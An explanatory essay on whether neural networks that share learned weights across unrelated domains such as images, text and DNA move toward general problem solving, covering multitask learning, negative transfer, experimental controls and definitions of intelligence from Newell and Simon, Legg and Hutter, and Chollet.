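# Does learned functionality shared across diverse domains signal general problem solving in AI?

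## How neural networks come to share parts across problems

Artificial neural networks recognise objects in photographs, translate text and read DNA sequences, and engineers use many of the same designs and training methods for all three. For a long time, though, what a network learned from photographs was not reused in networks for other kinds of data. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have tried to make networks also share learned parts across kinds of data with nothing obvious in common. They have asked whether this would bring machines closer to general problem solving, the ability to solve new kinds of problem with little new data and no redesign by people.

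### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers x into another list. In the simplest kind of layer, the output is σ(Wx + b), where W is a grid of numbers, b is a list of numbers, and σ is a simple, fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in W and b are called weights, and large networks have billions of them.

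A network's architecture is the number, width and type of its layers and the way they connect. The training procedure is the method for adjusting the network's weights. People usually choose both, but the final values of the weights come from the data. Two networks with the same architecture and training procedure can therefore have no learned content in common if one trained on faces and the other on birdsong.

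Suppose an agronomist has 600 photographs of tomato leaves, each with a label, healthy or diseased, and wants a network that can label new ones. The domain, the kind of data and problem, is photographs. The task is this particular step from leaf picture to label. Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

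θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the average loss, ∇L for its slope and α for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step thousands of times. The agronomist trains on 500 of the photographs and holds back the other 100. The agronomist judges the network by its test error, the share of those 100 it gets wrong, because a network can memorise 500 leaves and still fail on a new one.

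Because five hundred photographs are not many, the agronomist could start from a network that someone else has already trained on a million pictures of everyday objects, replace its last layer with a new one that has two outputs, and continue training on the leaves. The training on everyday objects is called pretraining, and the training on leaves is called fine-tuning. If the early layers stay fixed during fine-tuning, their weights are frozen. Transfer is any change in performance on the leaves that comes from pretraining. To measure it, the agronomist also needs to train a network with the same architecture, leaves and training procedure, but with random starting weights. This second run is a control, meaning that it differs only in the factor being tested.

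### Multitask learning

Multitask learning trains a network on several tasks together, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning handle tasks one after another. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) described a simple design that many later systems still follow, in which a single network has one set of inputs, a shared middle layer, and a separate output for each task. During training, the error signals from all the outputs add up at the shared layer, and its weights change to reduce the total error. In *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Crawshaw (2020) calls the larger modern version of this design a shared trunk.

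One of Caruana's experiments used simulated pictures of a road, each reduced to a single row of 32 pixels. The main task was to predict the steering direction. The multitask network had eight extra outputs, which predicted features such as the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two. It trained on the same pictures as the networks that learned steering alone, with labels added for the extra outputs. Its steering error was 0.058, about 16 percent lower than the 0.069 of the best steering-only network.

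In a more realistic medical example, a network learned to rank pneumonia patients by risk of death, using only what a doctor knows before admitting them to hospital. The database of 14,199 patients also contained 35 laboratory results that usually arrive only after admission, so these could not be inputs and instead served as extra outputs during training. The patients this network ranked as low-risk had death rates roughly 6 to 12 percent lower than those ranked as low-risk by a network trained on the ranking task alone, though only three of the five comparisons were statistically significant.

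Training a network on extra outputs can help it learn a feature that several tasks share. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, by Caruana, illustrates this with two tasks, "A or F" and "not-A or F", where F is a feature that is hard to compute from the inputs. When A is true, the first task's label is true whatever F is, so it gives no information about F. The second task's label depends on F only in those cases, so a network trained on both tasks gets information about F from every example. Extra outputs also help when the labels contain errors, because two labels that depend on the same feature, each with its own random errors, give a better estimate of that feature than one.

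Extra tasks might help a network for reasons unrelated to their content. Their outputs might act as random noise, which sometimes improves test error by making memorisation harder, or they might merely change how fast the first layer learns. To test this, Caruana shuffled the extra labels at random among the training examples, which kept the same mix of labels but removed any connection with the main task. In all three problems tested (road, doors and pneumonia), the benefit largely vanished and performance fell to about the single-task level. Shuffled tasks still use up room in the network, so Caruana also compared against single-task networks of several sizes. These results are stronger evidence than an improvement from joint training alone, because they tie the improvement to the content of the other tasks.

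### When sharing hurts

Sharing can also make a network worse. Two tasks may require different values for the same weights, in which case a training step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines negative transfer as any case in which data or knowledge from a source domain reduces learning performance in the target domain. If E(T) is the test error after training on the target T alone, and E(S, T) is the error after training that also uses a source S, the benefit of transfer is E(T) − E(S, T). Transfer is negative when this value is below zero.

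Both errors have to come from the same learning method, or the difference between them also reflects the change of method. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) therefore defines negative transfer for a particular combination of source dataset, target dataset and algorithm. Saying that photographs hurt language learning means little without stating the type of network and the amount of text.

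Training a model on one type of question doesn't always help it with another, even when both cover the same subject. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from 110 scientific papers on motor control and fine-tuned language models on different mixtures of them, in 751 runs. On their largest model, replacing an average task in the training mixture with definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 percentage points, but adding those multi-fact questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Training on all seven other question types in equal parts raised accuracy on the multi-fact questions only from 20 to 22 percent, while leaving out three of the seven raised it to 34 percent. These results come from a single domain and a single source of text, so a failure to transfer between distant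 domains would not be surprising.

The results are odder when networks learn from different kinds of data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, trained networks from scratch on equal amounts of web text and images and compared them with a network trained on the text alone. Adding real photographs slightly raised perplexity, by 0.075, where lower perplexity means better prediction of the next piece of text. Adding images of a single flat colour lowered it by 0.211, and adding images of random noise lowered it by 0.183. In these networks, text and images shared the layers that relate different parts of the input but had separate feed-forward layers, which process each part on its own. When the researchers made text and images share all the main layers, both did worse than in separate networks, even though the data each was paired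 with were of the simplest kind.

The researchers attribute the harm from photographs to competition for the network's limited capacity. The gain from noise is harder to interpret, but it cannot come from knowledge about the things in the pictures, because there are none. Caruana had already warned that two tasks may help each other in joint training without being related, since noise fed in through an extra output can have the same effect. An improvement from joint training is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the network learned anything from one domain about another.

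### From nearby tasks to distant domains

Tasks that all use photographs can share edge detectors, which are useful whether the picture shows a leaf or a lorry. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes how networks trained on images tend to learn much the same first layer, made of detectors for stripes at particular angles and for blobs of colour, almost regardless of the dataset or the loss function. The last layer depends heavily on the task. A network trained for one image task can therefore be adapted to another by keeping the early layers and replacing the final one.

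There is no obvious candidate for a part that photographs and DNA could share. A DNA sequence is a one-dimensional string of four letters with no brightness, while an edge detector compares the brightness of neighbouring points in two dimensions, so its grid of weights may not even fit. If something learned from photographs does help with DNA, it has to be more abstract than an edge, and nobody can say beforehand what it is. Caruana doubted that any theory of "relatedness" would ever reliably predict which tasks help each other, and had earlier concluded that the only way to find out was to try.

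In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network, the MultiModel, on eight datasets at once, which was a large scale at the time. The datasets covered labelled photographs from ImageNet, image captions, speech, the grammatical parsing of English sentences, and four translation tasks. Small input and output networks, one for each kind of data, converted images, sound and text to and from a common format. A large shared body did most of the computing in between.

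The joint network did about as well as separately trained versions on the big tasks, with 66 percent accuracy on ImageNet against 67 percent for the version trained on ImageNet alone. On speech, accuracy per token (a small piece of the output text) rose from 23 to 41 percent. Speech recognition and parsing both involve English text, so the large amount of English in the translation tasks can explain gains there. Kaiser and colleagues therefore also trained the parser with only ImageNet, an unrelated image task. The share of sentences it parsed without any mistake rose from 11.7 to 12.7 percent, compared with 14.5 percent when it was trained with all eight tasks.

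"One Model To Learn Them All" conjectures that parsing and image recognition share basic computational steps. But a gain of one percentage point is weak evidence, and the paper did not repeat the test with shuffled photograph labels or images of noise, so the gain could reflect something learned from photographs or just a side effect of having a second task. In the eight-task comparison, the joint network had 240 "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few handle any one input, while each single-task network had 60. Some of the joint network's advantage could have come from its larger number of experts.

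A year later, Meyerson's doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *Discovering Multi-Purpose Modules through Deep Multitask Learning* (2018), took up the same possibility. It opens with a doctor who has to predict the onset of a rare disease from very little data. The doctor can adapt techniques from related diseases and draw on general medical training. Meyerson suggests that even competitive judo might help by improving general problem-solving skills. The machine counterpart would be a network that diagnoses disease better because some of its parts had learned to judge the sentiment of tweets.

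The judo example is an illustration, and the dissertation offers no evidence that judo makes doctors better at diagnosis. Its other example describes actual research, in which network architectures for sequences, originally built for speech and language, were applied to genomes and heart monitoring. The researchers reused the architectures but trained the weights from scratch on the new data, so nothing a network had learned about English was used to analyze a genome. Meyerson called this "methodological modularity" and argued that it cannot combine knowledge from different problems as deeply as people or societies do, because it is limited to tools that people have noticed and refined. Complex solutions to several problems might share useful parts that no person would notice.

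Finding such parts across domains was difficult even in Meyerson's dissertation. Most of its systems shared whole layers or groups of layers, which could be reused only where inputs and outputs had the right shape and meaning. A layer that scans a picture in two dimensions, for example, loses its spatial meaning when its input is not spatial. The last system avoided this problem by dividing networks into much smaller blocks of equal size.

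That system became the basis of a paper with Risto Miikkulainen, who had supervised the dissertation. In *Modular Universal Reparameterization*, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2019) observed that deep learning already applies one small set of tools to very different problems. They called this methodological sharing, in which people decide what to share. They then asked what the domains might have in common that such sharing cannot capture. Most earlier multitask work had stayed within vision or within language. The MultiModel had covered both, but it replaced the specialised architectures with a new one. Meyerson and Miikkulainen wanted to keep the networks that specialists had already developed for images, text and DNA, and to share learned weights among them. Their method therefore had to determine automatically which piece of an image network should match which piece of a DNA network.

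## Sharing chosen by people and sharing found by learning

In methodological sharing, people choose the tools that different domains share. Meyerson and Miikkulainen took the success of one small toolset in so many domains as evidence that the problems have a lot in common. In learned sharing, two networks must share a trainable block of weights, so that training on one task changes weights that the other task also uses. In Meyerson's account, the regularities that people miss exist only as patterns in large arrays of such weights.

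This distinction combines the questions of what the domains share and whether people or an optimizer (a program that searches for better settings) determined the sharing. Domains can share a tool, such as gradient descent, or learned content, such as the weights that training produced. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes networks whose modules contain learned content. In some, people assign the modules to tasks by hand, and in others, training also determines the assignment.

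Whether one domain's data helped in another depends on whether learned content moved between them, regardless of whether people or learning arranged the sharing. For general problem solving, it also matters who or what arranged it, because a system that needs an engineer to pick its parts for every new problem still depends on people to redesign it.

### A counterfactual test

Sharing is learned to the extent that the shared thing would have been different if the source domain's data had been different. An experimenter can test this by keeping every human decision fixed, replacing the source data, and training again. If training produces the same result, that result does not depend on the particular source data, and using it in another domain is methodological sharing.

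Two runs on the same data also differ, because they start from different random weights, so s(D) and s(D′) have to differ by more than repeated runs do. Even then, the difference might not affect the target domain, so the experimenter also needs to measure the target error with both s(D) and s(D′).

Convolution is a fairly easy case. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position in a picture. As Meyerson and Miikkulainen point out, this amounts to a fully connected layer with blocks of weights shared across space. People built that sharing into the layer, and training only sets the weights. Some genomics networks also use convolution, along a single dimension. When such a network trains from scratch, it borrows the repeated grid from image research but none of the learned weights. Training the image networks on X-rays instead of photographs would have changed their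 weights but not the genomics network. The two domains therefore share only a method, even though each network reuses its own learned weights at many positions.

The agronomist also chooses to apply a network trained on pictures of everyday objects to tomato leaves. But the sharing is learned, because the network's weights carry over, and training on different pictures would have produced different weights. The sharing is also learned in TabPFN, a network that trains on artificial tables and then makes predictions for real ones, although people wrote the program that generates the tables.

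### Activation functions

Over a longer period, the distinction between sharing chosen by people and sharing found by learning is less clear, because people choose tools by trying them on data. An activation function is the simple nonlinear function σ in a layer. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a program learn its shape. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on examples held back from training. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU, the standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 datasets of tables, learned curves improved on ReLU enough to close the gap to decision trees, an older method that often outperforms neural networks on such data.

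Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers had arrived at designs that suit popular tasks through trial and error. If those tasks had used tabular data, the standard activation function might have been different. Some information about images probably reaches other domains through people's design choices, so the counterfactual test has to hold human decisions fixed.

Their experiments also show that the shared function can differ even when the data don't. On the same images, a search that started from a flat line produced a wavy curve that looked nothing like ReLU but worked about as well.

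Prakash A (2026), in *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures*, moved a learned curve, and nothing else, from one network to others. The curve has five coefficients:

φ(z) = a₀ + a₁ cos z + a₂ cos 2z + b₁ sin z + b₂ sin 2z

The activation function starts as an approximation of GELU. Prakash A trained its coefficients together with the three million weights of an image network on ImageNet, froze them, and used the resulting curve in new networks with random starting weights. In a new copy of the same architecture, the curve reached 63.91 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.45 percent for GELU. Prakash A then tried the curve in four smaller architectures on four other image datasets. It had the highest average accuracy of eleven activation functions in 15 of the 16 combinations.

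To test whether a sum of waves works just as well without training, Prakash A froze the untrained starting curve and compared it with the trained one in one of the architectures, at six depths and on all four datasets. The trained curve did better in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.09 and 3.94 percentage points, so training on ImageNet helped.

The counterfactual test requires a second source of data, however, and these coefficients came only from ImageNet. Perhaps any large dataset would have given the same curve, in which case the experiment found a better general-purpose tool. Five repeats on ImageNet gave nearly identical coefficients (one of them, b₁, averaged 0.846 with a standard deviation of 0.013), so even a small effect of training on English text, or on ImageNet with shuffled labels, would be easy to detect. Teney and colleagues' findings suggest that tabular data would give a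 different curve, though they used another learning method. All of Prakash A's targets were also pictures, so the transfer stayed within one domain.

### Architectures designed by an AI agent

In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) let an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running the language model GPT-5.4, choose the architecture of a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models). The agent edited the transformer's training program, trained the network for five minutes, and kept the edit if the network got better at predicting held-back data. Each run repeated this about 100 times. Five runs used drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, three used protein sequences, and five used English text.

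The best designs from the 13 runs were more alike within a domain than across domains (p = 0.004), so the data seem to have influenced the designs. Those for molecules, for example, tended to be shallower and wider. But when Wijaya trained each domain's best design on the other domains' data, the loss never rose by more than 0.8 percent, and in four of the six swaps it fell slightly. Wijaya's explanation is that the agent tried different things first in different domains, and that the domains did not need different designs.

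A threshold of 1 percent is generous because the gains were small. On English, the whole search lowered the loss by only about 2.6 percent, so using the protein design, which raises the loss by 0.8 percent, cancels roughly 30 percent of the gain. Still, the molecule design did as well on English as the English one, which supports Wijaya's explanation. The networks were also small, at 8.6 million weights, and results after five minutes of training only moderately predicted results after longer training. The rank correlation was 0.54 for the 20 designs that Wijaya also trained for two hours.

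By the counterfactual test, these designs depend on the data, but in ways that make little difference to performance. They also depend on human choices. Two of the agent's most useful edits were layers with gates and a form of attention (the operation that relates parts of the input to each other) that needs less compute. Both are standard in language model research, and GPT-5.4's training text presumably included papers about them, so to that extent the agent applied tools that people had already found.

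### Learning rules that are themselves learned

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards, and changes its weights to collect more of them. People normally write the equations that turn experience into changes in the weights, which are called the update rule. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced these equations with a second neural network and called the result DiscoRL.

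This second network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent should change. Its weights start out random, so at first the rule is useless. Many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all using the same rule. The system estimates how small changes to the rule's weights would affect the agents' performance, then adjusts the weights to improve it. After many repetitions, researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents in environments that weren't used to discover it.

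This update rule is a tool, but its content is learned, so sharing it between environments can count as learned sharing. Oh and colleagues came fairly close to running the counterfactual test. They trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and found that it also worked on two unfamiliar collections of environments. They then trained a second version, Disco103, on the Atari games plus those two collections, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rule gets stronger as the training environments become more numerous, varied and complex. The source data therefore seem to affect both the rule and how well it works elsewhere. But Disco103 was trained on both more environments and different ones, so it is harder to tell which property of the environments is responsible.

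The training environments may not need to closely resemble the tasks where a learned rule is later used. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a forerunner of DiscoRL only on toy environments, and it could still train agents to play Atari games reasonably well. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DiscoRL's procedure to train a rule on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. New agents did better with the trained rule than with its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, six of which people had designed. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the average score was −185 with the untrained rule and 47 with the trained one. DQN, a standard algorithm written by people, scored 188 and also beat the trained rule on the other five human-designed games.

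The comparison with the untrained rule shows that the learned content mattered, at least in the single discovery run that Gaspard had the resources for. It doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of games. Disco103 beat Gaspard's rule on five of the six human-designed games, but DiscoRL also had far more training. Disco57 took about 34 billion steps to reach its best version, whereas Gaspard's rule had 225 million.

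### Splitting a gain in two

Sharing can be learned and still account for little of an improvement. A new method for sharing between domains usually changes the network as well, and that change might help without any second domain. Let E₀ be the test error of the ordinary method on the target domain, E₁ the error of the new method when it trains on the target alone, and E₂ its error when it also learns from other domains. Then:

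E₀ − E₂ = (E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂)

total gain = method gain + cross-domain gain

Suppose the agronomist has 1,000 test photographs and a new method that builds networks from small reusable blocks (the numbers are invented). The ordinary network gets 200 leaves wrong. The new method gets 150 wrong when it trains on leaves alone, and 140 wrong when it also trains on birdsong. The total gain is 60 leaves, of which 50 come from the method and 10 from birdsong. Anyone who compared only the ordinary network with the one trained on both might credit birdsong with all 60. If the network trained on both had got 160 wrong, the total gain would still have been 40, even though birdsong had made the network worse. With 1,000 photographs, a difference of 10 could easily be chance, so the agronomist would need to repeat the runs.

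The gains in Prakash A's results can be split in the same way, although source and target are both pictures. In one small transformer on Food-101, a dataset of meal photographs, the best conventional activation function reached 34.12 percent accuracy. The five-coefficient curve reached 35.20 percent when learned on Food-101 and 35.83 percent when learned on ImageNet and then frozen. Of the total gain of 1.71 points, 1.08 came from the method and 0.63 from the transfer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the two versions of the curve tied, so the whole gain of about one point came from the method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the curve learned on the target did slightly worse than ReLU, and the transferred one did better. The split isn't exact, because the transferred curve stayed fixed during training while the other kept changing.

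Many studies report only E₀ and E₂. Meyerson and Miikkulainen measured all three errors for their image, text and DNA networks, so readers can separate the two gains in their results.

### Other explanations for a cross-domain gain

The difference E₁ − E₂ includes the effects of everything that changed when the second domain was added, and some of those changes may be unrelated to the domain's content.

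Better tuning is one possible explanation. Training settings, such as the step size, may happen to suit one network more than another, and researchers have a reason to work harder on the settings for their own method. They can control for this by tuning every network with the same search budget. Prakash A did this by trying 15 combinations of step size and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) for each activation function. The transferred curve then came first in 11 of the 16 cases, down from 15.

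Tuning can matter more than the change under study. In Wijaya's experiments on molecules, an agent that could only adjust training settings improved the loss 50 percent more than an agent that could also redesign the network. On English text, settings accounted for only 19 percent of the improvement. Without the settings-only runs, one could easily have credited the new designs in both domains.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, took a more cautious approach. They trained small language models briefly on abstract sequences and then on text, and compared them with a baseline trained on text alone. Both used the settings that worked best for the baseline, so any advantage from tuning went to the baseline.

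Pretraining also changes the scale of a network's starting weights. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that changing the size of a transformer's random starting weights can greatly affect how well it learns. Pretraining on another domain might therefore help only by providing weights of a convenient size. To rule this out, researchers shuffle the pretrained weights within each layer before training on the target, which keeps the same numbers but destroys their arrangement. Shinnick and colleagues also tried filling each grid of weights with new random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones.

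If a shuffled network does no better than one with an ordinary random start, scale cannot explain the gain. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), shuffling removed the benefit of every kind of abstract data except a sorting task, which kept part of its benefit. Scale may therefore explain some of the gain from sorting. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) describes the same control for image networks, where shuffling removed nearly all of the gain.

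A second domain can also act as a regularizer, making the target examples harder to memorise. Almost any extra task might do that. Researchers can control for this effect by using a partner task with its structure destroyed, like the shuffled labels in Caruana's experiments. For sequences, they can shuffle the order of the symbols, which preserves each sequence's length and symbol counts. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) did this, and all five of its abstract tasks stopped helping. The Meta and Oxford experiments, in which even images of random noise improved text prediction, show why this control is needed.

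Complete shuffling removes all the structure, so it cannot show which part was useful. Shinnick and colleagues made a smaller change. Their abstract sequences describe adding items to a stack and removing them, where the last item in is the first out. When they replaced the stack with a queue, where the first item in is the first out, the benefit for later question answering disappeared. The two kinds of sequence look very similar, so a general regularizing effect is unlikely to explain the stack's benefit.

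Adding a domain usually means more training, and sometimes more weights, as with the MultiModel's extra experts. Researchers can match the number of weights directly, but they have to choose whether to match training by the amount of target data or by the total number of steps. With equal target data, the network with a second domain trains for longer, while with equal total steps, it sees less target data. A gain with equal total steps is stronger evidence, because the other domain's data must have helped more than the target data they replaced. Shinnick and colleagues matched the amount of text instead, but their abstract data added only about 1 percent to the training, and that much extra training is probably too little to explain the improvement.

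## What general problem solving means, and the argument from shared modules

Meyerson and Miikkulainen asked whether general problem solving could arise when networks learn several very different tasks together. The answer depends on what counts as general problem solving, and researchers have proposed quite different tests for it.

### One method for many problems

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of the General Problem Solver (GPS), which the two wrote with J. C. Shaw. GPS uses means-ends analysis. A person first describes a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a set of operators that change one state into another. GPS compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If it can't apply the operator yet, it makes the missing condition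 a smaller goal and works on that first.

One kind of problem was to turn one logical formula into another using fixed rules. Near the end of a trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the program has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". Only the order of P and Q differs, so the program applies the rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", and the formulas match. Earlier in the trace, it drops a subgoal that is no easier than one it already has.

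GPS could also play chess and solve puzzles, according to textbook extracts from Taylor & Francis, though it never solved real-world problems. If general problem solving means that one method works on many kinds of problem, GPS had some success. But as UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* explains, people had to give it specific knowledge about each new area. GPS therefore relied on methodological sharing alone. People wrote the method, as well as the states, operators and table for each area, and nothing GPS did in logic changed how it solved a puzzle.

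The citation for Newell and Simon's 1975 ACM Turing Award credits them with showing that such mechanisms are enough "to solve interesting problems", a more modest claim than the program's name suggests. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) reports that Newell later worked on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

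### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that applies to any system. They boiled down many psychologists' definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent π chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

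There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

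The weights strongly affect an agent's score. If chess had a complexity of only 20 bits, perfect play would add less than one millionth to the score. Raising reward by just 0.01 in a 10-bit environment would add about ten times as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore ranks below a simple agent that records which actions have earned reward. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

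AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that even an approximate test is hard to build.

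*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal matters because problems such as diagnosing plants or reading genomes may have long descriptions, which would give them almost no weight in Υ. An agent could then score well without being much use for any of them.

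### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

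Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it takes in during training, as a fraction of the solution's length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing, given the starting system and the simplest program that gets a perfect score on the training examples. If the test contains nothing new, the difficulty is zero. The full formula also multiplies each task by the value people place on it, allows for the chance that training fails, and averages over a chosen range of tasks. The formula measures information by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

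Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.3, each after 0.4 of experience. The first started with a tenth of the solution and the second with six tenths. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of starting knowledge and experience gives the first a score of 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.6 and the second a score of 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.3. The first counts as twice as intelligent on this task because it started with less of the solution.

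A fair test needs a task that is new to the developers as well as the system, since otherwise they could solve it themselves and build in the answer. Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale such as Υ. In his view, human intelligence is general only over a certain range of tasks. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

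Chollet's definition is the closest to general problem solving in the sense of solving new kinds of problem with little new data and no human redesign. It also complicates the case for shared modules. If a module learned from photographs is built into a DNA network before the network sees any DNA, any part of the DNA solution that the module already contains counts as a prior. The network may need less experience, but it also starts with more knowledge, so its efficiency may not have improved. Chollet makes an exception for priors about how to learn, which count as part of intelligence itself. A module that speeds up learning on many tasks therefore counts for more than one that contains a piece of the answer, though both could lower the test error by the same amount.

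### The range of a module

All of these definitions apply to whole systems, whereas Meyerson measures how general a part is. Take a network, remove one module, and keep all the other weights fixed. Filling the gap so that the network does its task well is a small problem in itself, which Meyerson calls a pseudo-task. In the simplest case, if A is the part of the network before the gap, B the part after it and f the module, the network's prediction is:

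ŷ = B(f(A(x)))

The generality of f is the set of pseudo-tasks that it solves effectively. Meyerson then makes the much larger claim that a system's generality depends on how broadly its modules apply. For Meyerson, the "grand promise" of multitask learning is a compact set of universal modules that could solve all real-world problems.

### The argument for learned sharing

The argument in Meyerson's dissertation and the later paper with Miikkulainen goes roughly like this:

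1. General problem solvers in the real world rely on modules that serve many purposes.
2. People cannot find all such modules.
3. Learning can find some that serve very different domains.
4. Sharing learned modules across domains is therefore a key ingredient of general problem solving.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a general problem solver might not need the modules that people can't find. The argument also has to show that some of these modules are necessary, or at least very useful.

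### Must a general problem solver be modular?

Meyerson's main examples are a doctor and a consulting firm. The doctor would think more slowly and use more energy if every new problem activated the whole brain equally, and the firm would be slower if it couldn't put together projects from specialised teams. These efficiency arguments give a reason to expect modules in a general problem solver with limited time and energy, but they don't show that it needs them.

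Legg and Hutter put no limits on how an agent works internally, and AIXI, their best possible agent, isn't a collection of reusable modules in any obvious sense. But AIXI is impossible to run, so it is a weak counterexample to a claim about the real world.

The definition of "module" is a bigger problem. In Meyerson's framework, a module is almost any part of a network that can be cleanly removed and fitted somewhere else. Nearly every network is modular by that definition, so the premise is true but does not distinguish general problem solvers from other systems. Under a narrower definition, such as a part that does one recognisable job in several tasks, the premise is a substantial factual claim, and a couple of examples give it little support.

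Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. As Legg and Hutter recount, Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a single general ability. Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness, where scores for running, swimming and basketball would probably correlate too, partly because all three depend on lung capacity. Lungs are a multi-purpose module that helps with a wide range of activities, including many that played no part in human evolution, but even a very fit person can't live at the bottom of the ocean. A shared part can therefore make a system more versatile within some range without making it general in an absolute sense.

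### Do people need learning to find the modules?

People almost certainly miss some useful modules, such as the activation functions that Teney and colleagues' program found for tabular data. But each network can also learn what it needs from its own data, so sharing modules has to work better than that. It is most likely to do so when data are scarce, as with the rare disease in Meyerson's opening example. With a million labelled scans, a network could probably learn most of what it needs from the scans.

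The third premise rests mainly on Meyerson and Miikkulainen's own experiment, in which sharing weights between image, text and DNA networks improved the predictions for text and DNA. If that result is right, some modules serve very different domains. The experiment doesn't show how many such modules there are or whether they would help with an unfamiliar domain.

### Does one ingredient mean the rest are close?

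The history of computer chess suggests caution, because machines came to play well without the general abilities that people use. Chollet recalls that in 1973 Newell listed these abilities, including planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. If a machine needed all of them to play well, a champion chess program would have been close to a general problem solver. But Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, and what its designers had learned was useful only for similar board games.

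Shared modules could turn out the same way. To solve an unfamiliar problem, a system would also have to choose suitable modules, fit them together, and learn new ones when the old ones don't work. Meyerson and Miikkulainen started with an architecture people had designed for each task. They left for future work a system that collects modules over its lifetime and combines them in new ways as new tasks arrive. So even if sharing is a key ingredient, their method still lacks much of what a system would need to handle new problems without people redesigning it.

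### Why breadth of use proves little

In the limiting case of Meyerson's measure, the module is a single weight. Every network is made of weights, so this module fits in any network, and Meyerson calls it universal.

A single weight is a universal module only in a weak sense. If training can set the weight to a different value in each place, the module works everywhere, but the places share no learned content, only the use of a number. If the weight must keep the same value everywhere, say 0.3, the places do share learned content, but 0.3 will be wrong in most of them.

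Hashing Networks, which Meyerson mentions, offer a middle way. They randomly sort a layer's weights into groups and give every weight in a group the same value. Training can then find a value that works tolerably well for each group as a whole. If someone grouped weights from an image network and a text network this way, the two networks would share learned values even if images and text had no structure in common. To show that shared weights reflect structure common to both domains, an experimenter should therefore compare the learned grouping with a random one.

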